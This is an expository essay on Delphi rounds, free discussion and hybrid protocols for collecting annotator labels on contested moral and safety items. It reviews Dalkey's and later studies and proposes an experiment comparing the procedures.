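In a Delphi procedure, annotators first label each item alone, so the project has every initial label on record. They then learn, without meeting the other annotators, how the others answered, and label the item again.

The Delphi method comes from RAND, an American research organization that did much of this work for the Air Force. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) dates its central idea, repeated answers with controlled feedback, to work he and Olaf Helmer did in 1953. The method became popular for forecasting new technology. Dalkey thought the name was misleading because the method has little in common with an oracle.

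He describes three features, each aimed at a weakness of ordinary meetings. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant members. Feedback passes through a coordinator, who leaves out irrelevant talk. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so members don't have to agree.

### The steps

Suppose eight annotators judge the statement "This painkiller reply is harmful" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each reads the reply and the policy, answers alone and may write a reason. The coordinator calculates the median and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers. The annotators see these figures, perhaps with a summary of the reasons, and then keep or change their answers.

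Two recent Delphi studies differed in what they showed participants. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) asked 13 experts how to measure whether artificial records, which a model generates to resemble real ones, reveal information about real people. The experts commented on a long background report before rating anything, and between rounds each saw the full distribution of answers beside their own previous answer. *Take the Power Back* (Luther, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) asked activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech which parts of Instagram needed filters that users could set themselves, and which filters they wanted. The activists saw only the group's median ratings.

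The coordinator has a good deal of power over which items participants rate and how those items are worded. Luther and colleagues dropped every item that fewer than half of the participants rated as important, so an idea with early minority support could not gain more later. They also added features that participants had suggested, 37 in the second round and six in the third. Pilgram and colleagues refined their statements in response to the experts' comments. Rewording statements makes sense when a group is designing something together, but it makes changes in ratings hard to interpret. A participant whose rating rises from 2 to 4 may have changed her mind, or she may be responding to the improved wording. A labeling project should keep the item and the policy fixed between rounds. If the comments expose an unclear rule, the project should clarify it and collect new initial labels.

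In a collection also called *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) describe a "real-time" version in which a computer compiles the results, removing the delay between rounds. But if the computer displays results before everyone has answered, early answers can shape later ones, as they did in the parallel "worlds" of Macy and colleagues.

### Stopping at consensus or at stability

A coordinator can stop the rounds when the answers are close together (consensus) or when they no longer change (stability). The table shows how the eight annotators might answer over five rounds. The lower and upper quartiles are the medians of the lower four and upper four answers.

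| Round | Answers | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 |

If every annotator repeats her answer in round 3, a stability rule ends the process, and the project reports that five annotators consider the reply harmful and three do not. Under a rule that requires an interquartile range of 1 or less, the process continues to round 5, and the project reports a consensus that the reply is harmful. The median is 4 in both cases, and the only difference is that two of the three dissenters have moved to the middle of the scale by round 5, either because a reason convinced them or because they were tired of being asked.

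A consensus rule can also end the rounds too early. If answers range from 1 to 4 in the first round and are all 3 or 4 in the second, the rule is satisfied, although the group's answers may still be rising.

Pilgram and colleagues chose stability to avoid forcing a consensus, and checked for consensus only afterwards. Three rounds were enough to reach stability. By their definition, the experts reached a stable consensus in favor of ten of the 11 statements and a stable consensus on being uncertain about the remaining one, which proposed a numerical threshold.

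"Consensus" here meant an interquartile range of at most 1, a measure that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the answers. Two of the 13 experts disagreed with a statement that counted as consensus. In a large panel, almost a quarter of the members could strongly disagree without affecting the result.

The stability test can also miss changes of opinion in a small panel. Pilgram and colleagues treated a statement as stable if a statistical test, corrected for multiple testing, found no significant shift between two rounds. If that correction covered all 11 statements, the threshold was 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. Suppose eight of the 13 experts had changed their answers, all in the same direction. The probability of all eight moving the same way by chance is 2/256, or about 0.0078. That is above the threshold, so the statement would still have counted as stable. The test also detects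 only net shifts, so it could miss four experts moving up while four moved down. With small panels, it is better to count how many people changed their answers.

The number of rounds needed seems to vary. *The Delphi Technique* (1986), a six-round experiment, found that groups became stable after the fourth round.

The last step is to report the result. A median of 4 could come from eight annotators who all chose 4 or from the divided group in round 3. A project that labels contested replies should therefore publish all the answers from the first and last rounds, not just the median.

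### Dalkey's experiments with factual questions

Dalkey tested the method on 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions. They estimated, for example, how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. Few people would know the number, but most could make an informed guess, and Dalkey could look up the answer. Between rounds, the students usually saw the group's median and quartiles.

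After one round of feedback, the median was more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80, so it improved on 64% of the questions where it changed. A split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance, but Dalkey acknowledged that the gain in accuracy was small compared with the amount of convergence.

Dalkey also checked whether people would have improved just by thinking again. In two experiments, groups answered the same 20 questions twice without feedback. Counting both groups, the median improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16. When groups in these experiments first received feedback, the median improved on 23 and got worse on 16. Dalkey considered the contrast clear, but with so few questions, a difference this size could easily be chance.

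Dalkey's summary is that face-to-face discussion more often made group estimates less accurate, whereas anonymous feedback more often made them more accurate. The evidence about discussion came from three small studies:

- Ten graduate students formed two groups of five. For each of 20 questions, one group discussed the question and the other used Delphi rounds. The Delphi answer was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussed answer on seven. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time.
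- Twenty-three people answered 20 questions, saw feedback and answered again, then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. Feedback made the median better on eight questions and worse on four. The discussion that followed made it better on nine and worse on eight.
- In a study by Campbell, Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indices more accurately than groups that could work however they liked, and less accurately on two. When the Delphi groups then discussed some of the indices, seven of their nine answers got worse. Among the other groups, six of nine improved.

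Discussion made answers worse in only part of this evidence, and in the second study it helped slightly more than it hurt. *Group Judgment Technology*, a later memo from a project that Dalkey led, calls the advantage of anonymous feedback "slight".

### Two influences on a revised answer

Dalkey wanted to know why feedback improved accuracy when the students had learned only one another's guesses. Part of the explanation is that people who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed it.

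Suppose the maximum daily dose of the painkiller is 8 tablets, and five annotators guess 7, 8, 9, 14 and 22. Their mean is 12 and their median is 9. The three lowest keep their answers, while the other two see that they are far from the median and both move to 12. The mean falls to 9.6, much closer to the correct answer, even though the two who changed were only following the group.

The median stays at 9 because a median changes only when somebody crosses it. But in Dalkey's experiments the group medians improved more often than not, so people must have been doing more than drifting toward the median. Dalkey compared people who had started equally far from the median and found that those further from the true answer changed their answers more.

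He describes this as two forces, the "pull of the median" and a much weaker pull toward the true answer. He could not explain the weaker pull, since nobody had told the students the true answers. Perhaps the students who were badly wrong also knew less about the subject, felt less sure and changed their answers more readily.

In the first round, errors tended to be smaller on questions where the answers were close together, so agreement was a sign of accuracy. After feedback, errors were larger for the same amount of spread, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. A narrow range of final answers is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than an equally narrow range of initial answers.

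### Sackman's criticism and later reviews

RAND published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a severe critique of its own method. Sackman looked at about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by the standards psychologists apply to questionnaires and experiments. He objected that coordinators chose their experts unsystematically, that laypeople often gave much the same answers as experts, and that vague questions invited snap judgments. Hardly anyone had checked the results against outside facts. He described the agreement in the final rounds as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and urged governments and companies to stop using Delphi until experiments had validated it.

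Sackman admitted that he had not systematically compared Delphi with rival methods or proved most applications unreliable. Some evidence from outside checks already existed. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, had eight groups of about 20 people make 40 short-range predictions, and found satisfactory answers for 32 of them. Delphi worked at least as well on these as it had on almanac questions.

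Defenders of Delphi can also distinguish the method from its misuse. Linstone and Turoff's collection ends with a checklist of eight pitfalls, including sloppy execution, illusory expertise and overselling. Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory*, argue that laboratory experiments often test something quite different from the original method, for example because they do not control how expert the participants are. This is a fair criticism of experiments in which students guess the number of telephones in Africa. But if defenders always blame a poor result on the version tested, no experiment could show that Delphi itself fails. They would have to specify in advance what counts as a proper Delphi and then test it.

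The best summary of the experiments comes from Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*:

| Comparison | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining individual answers without contact | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods, which also set rules for how members contribute. Its benefit may therefore come from structure in general rather than from anonymity or repeated rounds.

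The table counts studies but does not show how large the differences were. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there are few validation studies and that many leave out important details of their methods. Still, 12 studies to two is a good record, and it answers Sackman's complaint that nobody had tested the method against facts.

It does not answer his charge of group suggestion. In the tablet example, the mean became more accurate because two people gave in to the group. On factual questions, a project may not mind why people changed their answers if the result is closer to the truth, but it usually can't check whether a moral label has moved closer to the truth.

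### Numbers, reasons and facts as feedback

Feedback can include reasons as well as numbers, which might make the procedure less like conformity. In Dalkey's test, adding reasons did not make the answers more accurate. He asked people with unusual answers to explain them and showed the group a summary in the next round, while a control group saw only medians and quartiles.

In *MicroTalk*, by contrast, workers became more accurate after reading a stranger's counterargument. This may be because they could check the argument against the sentence in front of them, while a student who reads that Africa must have had few telephones because it had few large cities can only compare one guess with another.

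If this is right, a Delphi round should help most when the reasons point to something in the item or the policy, such as "The user mentions a child in the second line," because other participants can easily check them. "People should be free to know the dose" may be a perfectly good reason, but it is not easy to check.

Verified facts seem to help more than other people's opinions. According to *Group Judgment Technology*, giving groups more facts greatly improved their accuracy, though each further fact added less. For the painkiller reply, the coordinator could look up the official maximum dose and include it in the feedback. This would probably help more than telling each of the eight annotators what the other seven had guessed.

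Dalkey also suggested telling each person only where their own answer ranked, for instance that it was higher than 80% of the others, instead of showing them the median. They would have a reason to think again but no exact number to move toward. An annotation project could do the same, although on a five-point scale people could often guess where the majority was.

Another option is to give more weight to people who rate themselves as competent. Dalkey found that the members with the highest self-ratings were no more accurate than the whole group, though the group's errors were smaller when its average self-rating was high. *Group Judgment Technology* reports that later experiments improved accuracy by selecting members based on their self-ratings.

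### From facts to values

Dalkey's experiments dealt only with facts, but organizations were already using Delphi for value judgments, such as how much weight to give each of their goals. He acknowledged that most people saw no clear sense in which such judgments could be true. Yet a board that draws up a list of goals would hardly accept that any other list would be just as good. He therefore proposed to assume that there is a "correct" judgment which the group is trying to estimate, and to test three consequences of this assumption:

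1. Individual judgments should not be arbitrary. One sign of this is a distribution of answers with a reasonable shape, not flat or piled up at both ends.
2. Judgments should converge after feedback.
3. Similar groups should reach similar judgments, and should move in the same direction after feedback.

Dalkey and Rourke (1971) put this program into practice in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*. They asked two groups of UCLA students to list and rate the things that mattered to higher education and to the quality of life. Most distributions of ratings were roughly bell-shaped, with a single peak. Ratings were highly correlated across groups and across rating methods. The students changed their answers about as often as people did on factual questions, and their answers converged about as much. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits both value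 judgments and factual ones.

Contested moral labels may not produce the same distributions. Hardly anyone thinks that health is unimportant to the quality of life, so one would expect its ratings to have a single peak. In the moral debates that Navajas and colleagues studied, many participants chose one end of the scale or the other. If such ratings cluster at both ends, they fail Dalkey's first test, but that would not make them arbitrary, because two groups of people with settled and opposite convictions would produce the same pattern.

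The agreement between groups shows that the ratings were reliable. But both groups came from one university and probably shared much of their upbringing and outlook. Two groups of students from a very different society might also have agreed with each other but disagreed with these two.

### What convergence can show

The argument from convergence is the most important one, because convergence is what Delphi rounds reliably produce. A simple equation based on Dalkey's two forces shows where the argument goes wrong:

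new answer = x + a(M − x) + b(T − x)

Here x is a person's first answer, M is the group's median and T is the true answer. The pull toward the median has strength a, and the pull toward the truth has strength b. This is tidier than Dalkey's analysis but captures the main idea.

M and T are the same for any two people, so revision multiplies the distance between their answers by (1 − a − b). Convergence therefore depends on the sum of a and b, and we cannot tell from it how much each contributed. The table shows this for five people who estimate the maximum dose when the true answer is 8 tablets.

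| | Answers | Median | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Pull of the median only (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Both pulls (a = 0.4, b = 0.1) | 11.4, 12.4, 13.4, 14.4, 15.4 | 13.4 | 4 |

The answers converge by the same amount in the last two rows, but the median gets closer to the truth only in the last one. Dalkey could tell these cases apart because he knew T. Dalkey and Rourke had no T for the quality of life, so they could observe convergence but could not know whether the second force caused any of it.

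Their finding that values and facts converged about equally does not help either. The pull of the median caused most of the movement on factual questions, so we would expect value judgments to converge nearly as much even if they responded only to the median. Asch's participants also moved toward the rest of the group when it was plainly wrong.

A shift in the median would be more informative than convergence, since people moving toward the median does not by itself change it. Dalkey's third test, that similar groups should move in the same direction, uses this idea. But a shared shift would show only that something attracted both groups, which could be a better judgment or the answer their society considers respectable. The mock juries in the study by Sunstein and colleagues consistently moved toward higher dollar awards, and that alone did not make the higher awards more just.

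Other evidence suggests that some people treat the median as an authority. In a study in Linstone and Turoff's collection, Mulgrave and Ducanis took 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, through three Delphi rounds. The questions covered facts, predictions about American values in 1980 and opinions on what those values should be. The most dogmatic students changed their answers significantly more often than the least dogmatic, the opposite of what Mulgrave and Ducanis had expected. They suggest that dogmatic people look for an authority to follow, and that these students followed the median because they had no other authority available.

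In the study by Luther and colleagues, a rise in agreement is easy to misread. Support for filtering Instagram comments by topic went from 66.7% in the first round to 92.3% in the second, after participants had seen the median rating. The percentages reported for this part of Instagram fit 22 of 33 people in the first round and 36 of 39 in the second, so part of the rise could come from who answered. Even if all six additional people were in favor, support among the other 33 would have risen from 22 to 30. Those people may have thought harder about the filter, compared it with the newly added ones or followed the group. The study had no comparison group that rated the features twice without feedback, so we cannot tell these explanations apart. The study was meant to find out which tools people wanted, and the first-round ratings are useful for that by themselves.

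### Better tests for value judgments

An experiment could measure how much the median shifts moral labels without requiring a known true answer. Suppose a strict panel and a lenient panel have already rated the same replies. A project could randomly show new annotators the median from one panel or the other, without saying which. Both medians would be genuine, so the project would not mislead anyone. If annotators moved toward whichever number they saw, and by similar amounts, the convergence would come from the number. Some annotators could also see the reasons from each panel without the median, to test whether the reasons have a separate effect.

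Researchers can also check whether a group's value judgments predict something outside the group. *Group Judgment Technology* mentions experiments in which people rated possible careers against their personal goals. Group ratings of the goals predicted individuals' choices more reliably than individual ratings did. This is better evidence than convergence, but it may only show that averaging reduces random error, which it would do without any feedback.

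Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, because there is no objective measure of how hard code is to understand. Five experienced engineers ranked eight pieces of code over three Delphi rounds, and the researchers treated the agreed ranking as correct. They then compared it with 14 measurements from 44 students. The time students took to answer questions about what the code would do matched the ranking best. This gives the ranking some outside support, although with eight pieces of code and 14 measurements, one good match could be luck.

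A safety team could likewise check whether replies that a panel rated as harmful later led to more injuries or complaints. That would test the panel's judgment of the danger, but not how the panel weighed the danger against a user's freedom to know the dose.

Whether a Delphi round is appropriate also depends on what the annotators think they are estimating. Dalkey mentions in a footnote that feedback produces very little convergence when people say how they personally feel about a question. This seems to conflict with his later study with Rourke, but the students in that study may have been estimating what matters to people in general. The question "How harmful would most users consider this reply?" has a true answer that a survey could reveal, and an annotator who moves toward the median is using the other annotators' ratings as evidence about it. If she is asked "How harmful do you consider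 this reply?", the median gives her no information about her own view, and her first-round answer is probably the best record of it.

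## Delphi rounds and free discussion compared for contested labels

No published experiment appears to have given the same moral or safety items to some annotators in Delphi rounds and to others in free discussion. The evidence that Delphi tends to do better than ordinary discussion comes from questions whose answers researchers could check.

Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) make the nearest comparison in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*. They had online juries deliberate and later reconvened the same people on a similar case, changing the names jurors saw for one another so that nobody realized the group had met before. Juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because deliberation strengthened their initial majorities. Pooling the members' views without deliberation made decisions less consistent.

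That favors discussion if the main goal is repeatable labels. But pooling answers once is not a Delphi procedure, in which participants see feedback and then answer again. And if discussion consistently strengthens a jury's majority view, it will also consistently leave the same minority view out of the labels.

*Family Systems Care*, a study of ethics in health care, used both Delphi rounds and free discussion but did not compare them. Nineteen clinicians answered three anonymous surveys while a panel of four held six meetings. Each survey opened with a summary of the panel's ideas, so the anonymous answers were not independent of the discussion.

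### Six points of comparison

The evidence that the procedures differ, given in the last column of the table, is weaker than the evidence about each one separately.

| Criterion | Delphi rounds | Free discussion | Evidence for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of reasons | Written comments, with no reply until the next round | Annotators can question a reason at once | Tested only on factual questions |
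| Pressure to agree | Comes from the median and from repeated asking | Comes also from colleagues who know who is holding out | Partly tested on moral labels |
| Weight of confident members | They cannot talk over others, but can refuse to move | They can speak first and longest | Tested only on factual questions |
| Survival of minority views | First labels stay on record | First labels vanish unless the project collects them | Inferred |
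| Finding an unclear rule | Depends on written reasons and an alert coordinator | Often quick, but the group may invent its own rule | Inferred |
| Cost | Several labels per person and a coordinator | Several people free at the same time | Inferred |

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. Many organizers seem to want some live exchange, since more than half of the Delphi studies in the systematic review *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators* held at least one physical meeting. According to the review, a meeting lets one member dominate, but without one, people may never find out why they disagree.

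The evidence on pressure to conform comes from experiments that varied one feature of the two procedures. Lisciandra and colleagues found no conformity when people only read others' answers on a screen, but Fedorov did find it, so anonymity probably reduces the pressure without removing it.

Anonymity also hides a speaker's looks, tone of voice, reputation and seniority. *What are the top priorities of patients and clinicians* lists all four as sources of unequal influence in meetings. Becker's network experiment is the best test of unequal influence, but it used only factual estimates.

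Delphi's advantage for minority views comes mostly from having participants label privately before any contact with each other. A project can collect the same private labels before a free discussion with little extra work. What happens to the minority afterwards is uncertain under either procedure.

Delphi rounds may not be cheaper than free discussion. Chen and Zhang paid workers $20 to rate and discuss ten items, or $2 per item. Workers who rated ten comments for toxicity on their own earned $7, or $0.70 per item. Three Delphi rounds at that rate would cost $2.10 per item, though people who only confirm an earlier answer would need less time. These figures exclude the cost of a coordinator to summarize the comments in Delphi rounds and a facilitator to get people into the same chat for discussion.

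### Three items under both procedures

Suppose five annotators rate the harmfulness of three replies, again on a scale from 0 to 10. Each reply gives a maximum dose of a painkiller.

For the first reply, four annotators overlook the user's mention that the medicine is for her young daughter. They rate the reply 2, 2, 3 and 4, while the fifth annotator rates it 9. If the feedback contains only numbers, the fifth annotator learns that the median is 3 and may come down to 6, which brings the ratings closer together but leaves the median wrong. If the feedback includes the fifth annotator's comment that the user is asking about a child, the others can check it in seconds and might all move to 8 or 9.

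Free discussion would work just as well if the dissenting annotator spoke up, but she might not after hearing four colleagues call the reply harmless. In a Delphi round with comments, she writes down her reason before she knows that the others disagree.

The second reply repeats the dose printed on the packet, and the policy forbids "medical advice". Three annotators think printed information is not advice and give 1, 2 and 2. The other two think any dose is advice and give 8 and 9. After seeing the median of 2, those two may drop to 5 and 7. But in another group, three of the five might favor the broad reading, and the other two would then raise their ratings after seeing a high median. Each group would converge, but on a different reading of the policy, and the dataset would contain both.

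In Delphi rounds, comments could reveal that people are answering different questions, provided the coordinator notices. In free discussion, somebody is likely to ask what the others count as advice, but the group risks choosing an interpretation by itself and moving on. Under either procedure, the remedy is to clarify the rule and start again.

For the third reply, all five annotators have noticed the same facts, and the policy tells them to weigh an adult user's freedom to know against the risk of misuse. They rate it 2, 3, 7, 8 and 8. After three Delphi rounds, the ratings might be 4, 5, 7, 7 and 8. A group that has to agree might record a 7, although two members would still say 2 and 3 in private. Both results hide the disagreement, and neither shows that the two lenient annotators weighed anything wrongly.

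Discussion can still help annotators check whether they disagree about values. Suppose the user mentioned a stressful month, and one annotator asks how the others would rate the reply without that remark. If they would all give it a 2, their dispute is about how much danger the remark signals, which is largely a factual question. If they would still be split, the project should report the split.

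### Projects that mix the two

Teams rarely know in advance which of these problems an item has, so some collect separate labels first and then discuss only a subset of the items.

Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, did this with 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish. Their procedure had three stages:

1. Three annotators per language separately marked each clip as toxic, not toxic or "cannot say".
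2. Each annotator reviewed the majority label for every clip alone and flagged those she disagreed with. Clips that had received three different labels went to discussion automatically.
3. The annotators discussed the flagged clips in their language group, starting with the reasons of the person who had flagged the clip. If they could not agree, they recorded "no consensus".

"Cannot say" means that the annotators agree that nobody could decide from the clip, for example because they can't tell whether a speaker is joking, while "no consensus" means that they disagree. The final dataset has 40 "cannot say" clips and eight "no consensus" clips. Most datasets would have forced all 48 into "toxic" or "not toxic". Bell and colleagues kept these clips separate from the rest, so they could test four toxicity detectors on them. Two detectors never called any of the clips toxic, while the other two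 sometimes did.

All three annotators agreed on 66% of clips, two outvoted one on 32%, and all three differed on 2%. Only 7% of clips went to discussion, including that last 2%, so in the second stage annotators contested roughly one in six of the two-to-one majorities and let the rest stand. Some outvoted annotators must have noticed a mistake of their own, while others may have doubted themselves or thought the clip not worth a meeting. The final label is the same in every case, but an extra button at this stage could have separated "I made a mistake" from "I still disagree".

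The initial labels were not fully independent either, because the annotators, who also co-wrote the paper, met often during the first stage to discuss problem cases and refine the guidelines.

For *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired two groups of four part-time annotators for ten weeks to label comments from news sites for qualities such as compassion, alienation and moral outrage. Each group had three training sessions, in which annotators labeled examples alone, compared their answers and helped improve the definitions. The annotators then worked separately but met a researcher every week to review how much they had agreed and discuss hard examples.

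Krippendorff's alpha was on average 0.248 higher than in older data from crowd workers who had no such contact. For moral outrage, it was 0.532, compared with 0.300 in the older data. The comparison was not randomized, and the new annotators had also been interviewed and trained. Better definitions may explain part of the gain. In two pilot studies with crowd workers, the highest alpha for any quality rose from 0.25 to 0.43 without any meetings, after the researchers rewrote the definitions.

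Higher agreement could also come from a shared outlook. None of the annotators who answered a survey placed themselves at or to the right of the political center, and one found it hard to stay unbiased about far-right politics. Another said the meetings had shown that they were all "more or less, on the same page". That could mean the annotators understood the definition well, or that a like-minded group was settling into its habits.

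Base wages for the 11,973 comments would have been about $20,000 if all eight annotators had worked their full hours. This excludes raises, bonuses and the researchers' time.

### Labels before and after discussion

Some dataset papers report agreement before and after discussion. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (Luo, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) had three senior researchers judge whether sentences from reviews of scientific papers were toxic. On the first 50 sentences, discussion raised their agreement only from 0.55 to 0.63 (Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's for more than two annotators). The two who agreed most then labeled another 300 sentences, and discussion raised their agreement from 0.60 to 0.92.

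The larger rise therefore comes from a pair the team had selected for agreeing. The final benchmark also contains only sentences on which the annotators agreed, including 277 of the 300, so it does not test models on the sentences that two compatible colleagues could not settle.

The discussions did clarify a rule for small words such as "just" and "any", which can make criticism sound emotional. The annotators had disagreed about these words. They decided that a word is assertive and not toxic if it is not on the list of emotive expressions and removing it would weaken the criticism. This rule is more useful to other teams than a high kappa because they can apply or reject it.

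In *CIVICS* (2024), a dataset for studying cultural values in language models, three annotators initially disagreed about the labels for 156 of 699 prompts. Some had added a label only when they saw a matching keyword, and others whenever it seemed relevant. After discussion, all three agreed on 638 prompts according to the paper's count, or 655 according to its percentage (93.72%), so discussion settled 95 or 112 of the 156 disagreements. That rate is high for a dataset about values, but the disputes were mostly about how generously to apply labels, not about whose values were right.

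A difference in thresholds can be harder to interpret when one annotator is new. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The team resolved disagreements through discussion and adjudication, and revised the guidelines. The newcomer may have misunderstood the task, but the returning annotators' similar answers may partly reflect habits they picked up together in earlier rounds. Delphi feedback would not have preserved the newcomer's view, because when two of three people agree, the median is their answer.

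Teams can also lose minority views without changing anyone's mind, by keeping annotators who agree with the others. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) warns that focusing on agreement can artificially inflate it and suppress natural variation in moral judgment. The team told its 27 student annotators to be consistent but not to ignore their own beliefs. It then kept five of them for the rest of the work, partly because they agreed well with the others.

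A written record of reasons helps with all of these problems. In Rizvi's project, researchers watched the annotators discuss their disagreements and took notes on why each person had chosen a label. Researchers can later use such notes to tell whether an annotator changed a label after correcting a mistake or after conceding to others.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi procedure that puts a discussion between two private estimates. The letters stand for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate". Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, used it to predict 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish:

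1. Investigate. Each participant privately gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, and said how confident they were that the truth lay in that range.
2. Discuss. Participants saw their group's answers under code names. For ten days they sent comments to a facilitator, who passed them on to the group by email each day.
3. Estimate. Each participant gave a second private answer.
4. Aggregate. The researchers averaged the answers, so nobody had to agree.

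To make the ranges comparable, the researchers stretched or shrank them all to 80% confidence. If someone's best estimate is 4 and they are 50% confident in a range from 2 to 7, the distance from 4 to each end is multiplied by 80/50, or 1.6. The new range runs from 0.8 to 8.8.

The comments corrected some simple mistakes. One participant had written 60 instead of 0.6, and another had misremembered where a reef was. The first round also showed that people had understood two questions differently, and the facilitator clarified them before the second. Pooled answers were almost always better than individual answers, and the second round improved them further. However, no group answered twice without discussion, so part of that improvement may come from clearer questions or from answering again. Of the 76 people who completed the first round, 18 dropped out before the second.

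Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, found that the protocol also did well on geopolitical forecasts compared with a simple average and a prediction market. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the protocol to estimates of AI risk, and experts are asked for a written rationale with each initial estimate.

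For annotation, the protocol lets annotators reply to one another and then give their final answers privately. Its weaknesses are in the last step, when the answers are combined. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the usual ways of combining them assume that experts judge independently, which is doubtful after a discussion. Some versions also weight experts by their scores on test questions, which can give one person all the weight. Hemming and colleagues used equal weights, and a project with moral labels would have to do the same because the moral part has no answer key.

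Hemming and colleagues describe structured protocols of this kind as restricted to questions of fact. The horizon scan comes closer to a value judgment, because its participants scored developments in bioengineering to decide which deserved attention. They used discussion to agree on what terms meant, but not to agree on scores, which stayed anonymous in both rounds. Annotators could do the same. But if the third painkiller reply went through the protocol, the two lenient annotators would still see that they were outnumbered, so their second ratings would call for the same caution as any other answer given after contact with other annotators.

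Another hybrid is the group Delphi. In *Is this sedation?*, palliative care specialists had to decide which drug doses count as sedating. They met in five small groups that each filled in one questionnaire, and the organizers changed the groups' membership every round. Remixing makes it harder for one group to develop its own interpretation of a rule. It also spreads a persuasive member's view from group to group, so agreement between later groups is not independent confirmation.

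### An experiment with four arms

To decide between the procedures, researchers could recruit annotators, have each of them label every item alone with a written reason, and form groups of five. They would then randomly assign the groups to four arms:

1. Members answer again alone.
2. Members see the distribution of the group's labels and answer again.
3. Members see the distribution with anonymous reasons and answer again.
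4. Members discuss the items freely and then answer again in private.

Participants in every arm write a reason at the start, because writing one may itself change their answers. The difference between the first two arms measures the effect of numbers, and the difference between the second and third measures the added effect of reasons. The fourth arm adds names, replies and speaking order together, so a difference from the third would show that live contact matters, but not which of the three made the difference.

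Half of the groups in each arm should contain people from both sides of an issue, and half should be like-minded. If researchers sort people by their initial labels, the like-minded groups would drift toward the middle even without contact, because people who give extreme labels tend to give milder ones the second time. The researchers can detect this drift in the first arm by sorting its members into groups on paper in the same way.

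The items should cover overlooked facts, unclear rules and conflicts of values, and the researchers should not tell the annotators which kind each item is. For overlooked facts, the researchers would count how many annotators corrected their labels. For unclear rules, they would check whether anyone reported the problem and whether separate groups settled on the same reading. For conflicts of values, they would measure the spread of the private labels and how far each group's average moved away from the average initial label of all participants.

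Three or four weeks later, everyone would label the items again in private, along with a few new ones that raise the same issues. This would help distinguish people who had changed their minds from those who had only conceded.

The study would have to be large because the group, not the person, is the unit of comparison. Suppose the shift in a group's average has a standard deviation of 1 point across groups, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point between two arms at the usual 5% significance level. They need

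2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.5² ≈ 63 groups per arm

That makes 252 groups, or 1,260 people. Detecting an equally large difference between an arm's effect on mixed groups and its effect on like-minded groups would take about 126 groups for each combination of arm and composition, or some 5,000 people in all. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the reef study, recruitment would have to be about a third higher.

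Delphi rounds with reasons would be the better choice if they corrected as many overlooked facts as discussion did and shifted labels on value conflicts less. If discussion exposed many more unclear rules, a project could use it to write the guidelines and then have other annotators label alone. If the distribution alone shifted labels on value conflicts as much as the distribution with reasons did, the numbers would be causing most of the shift, and a project could test feedback that contains only the reasons.
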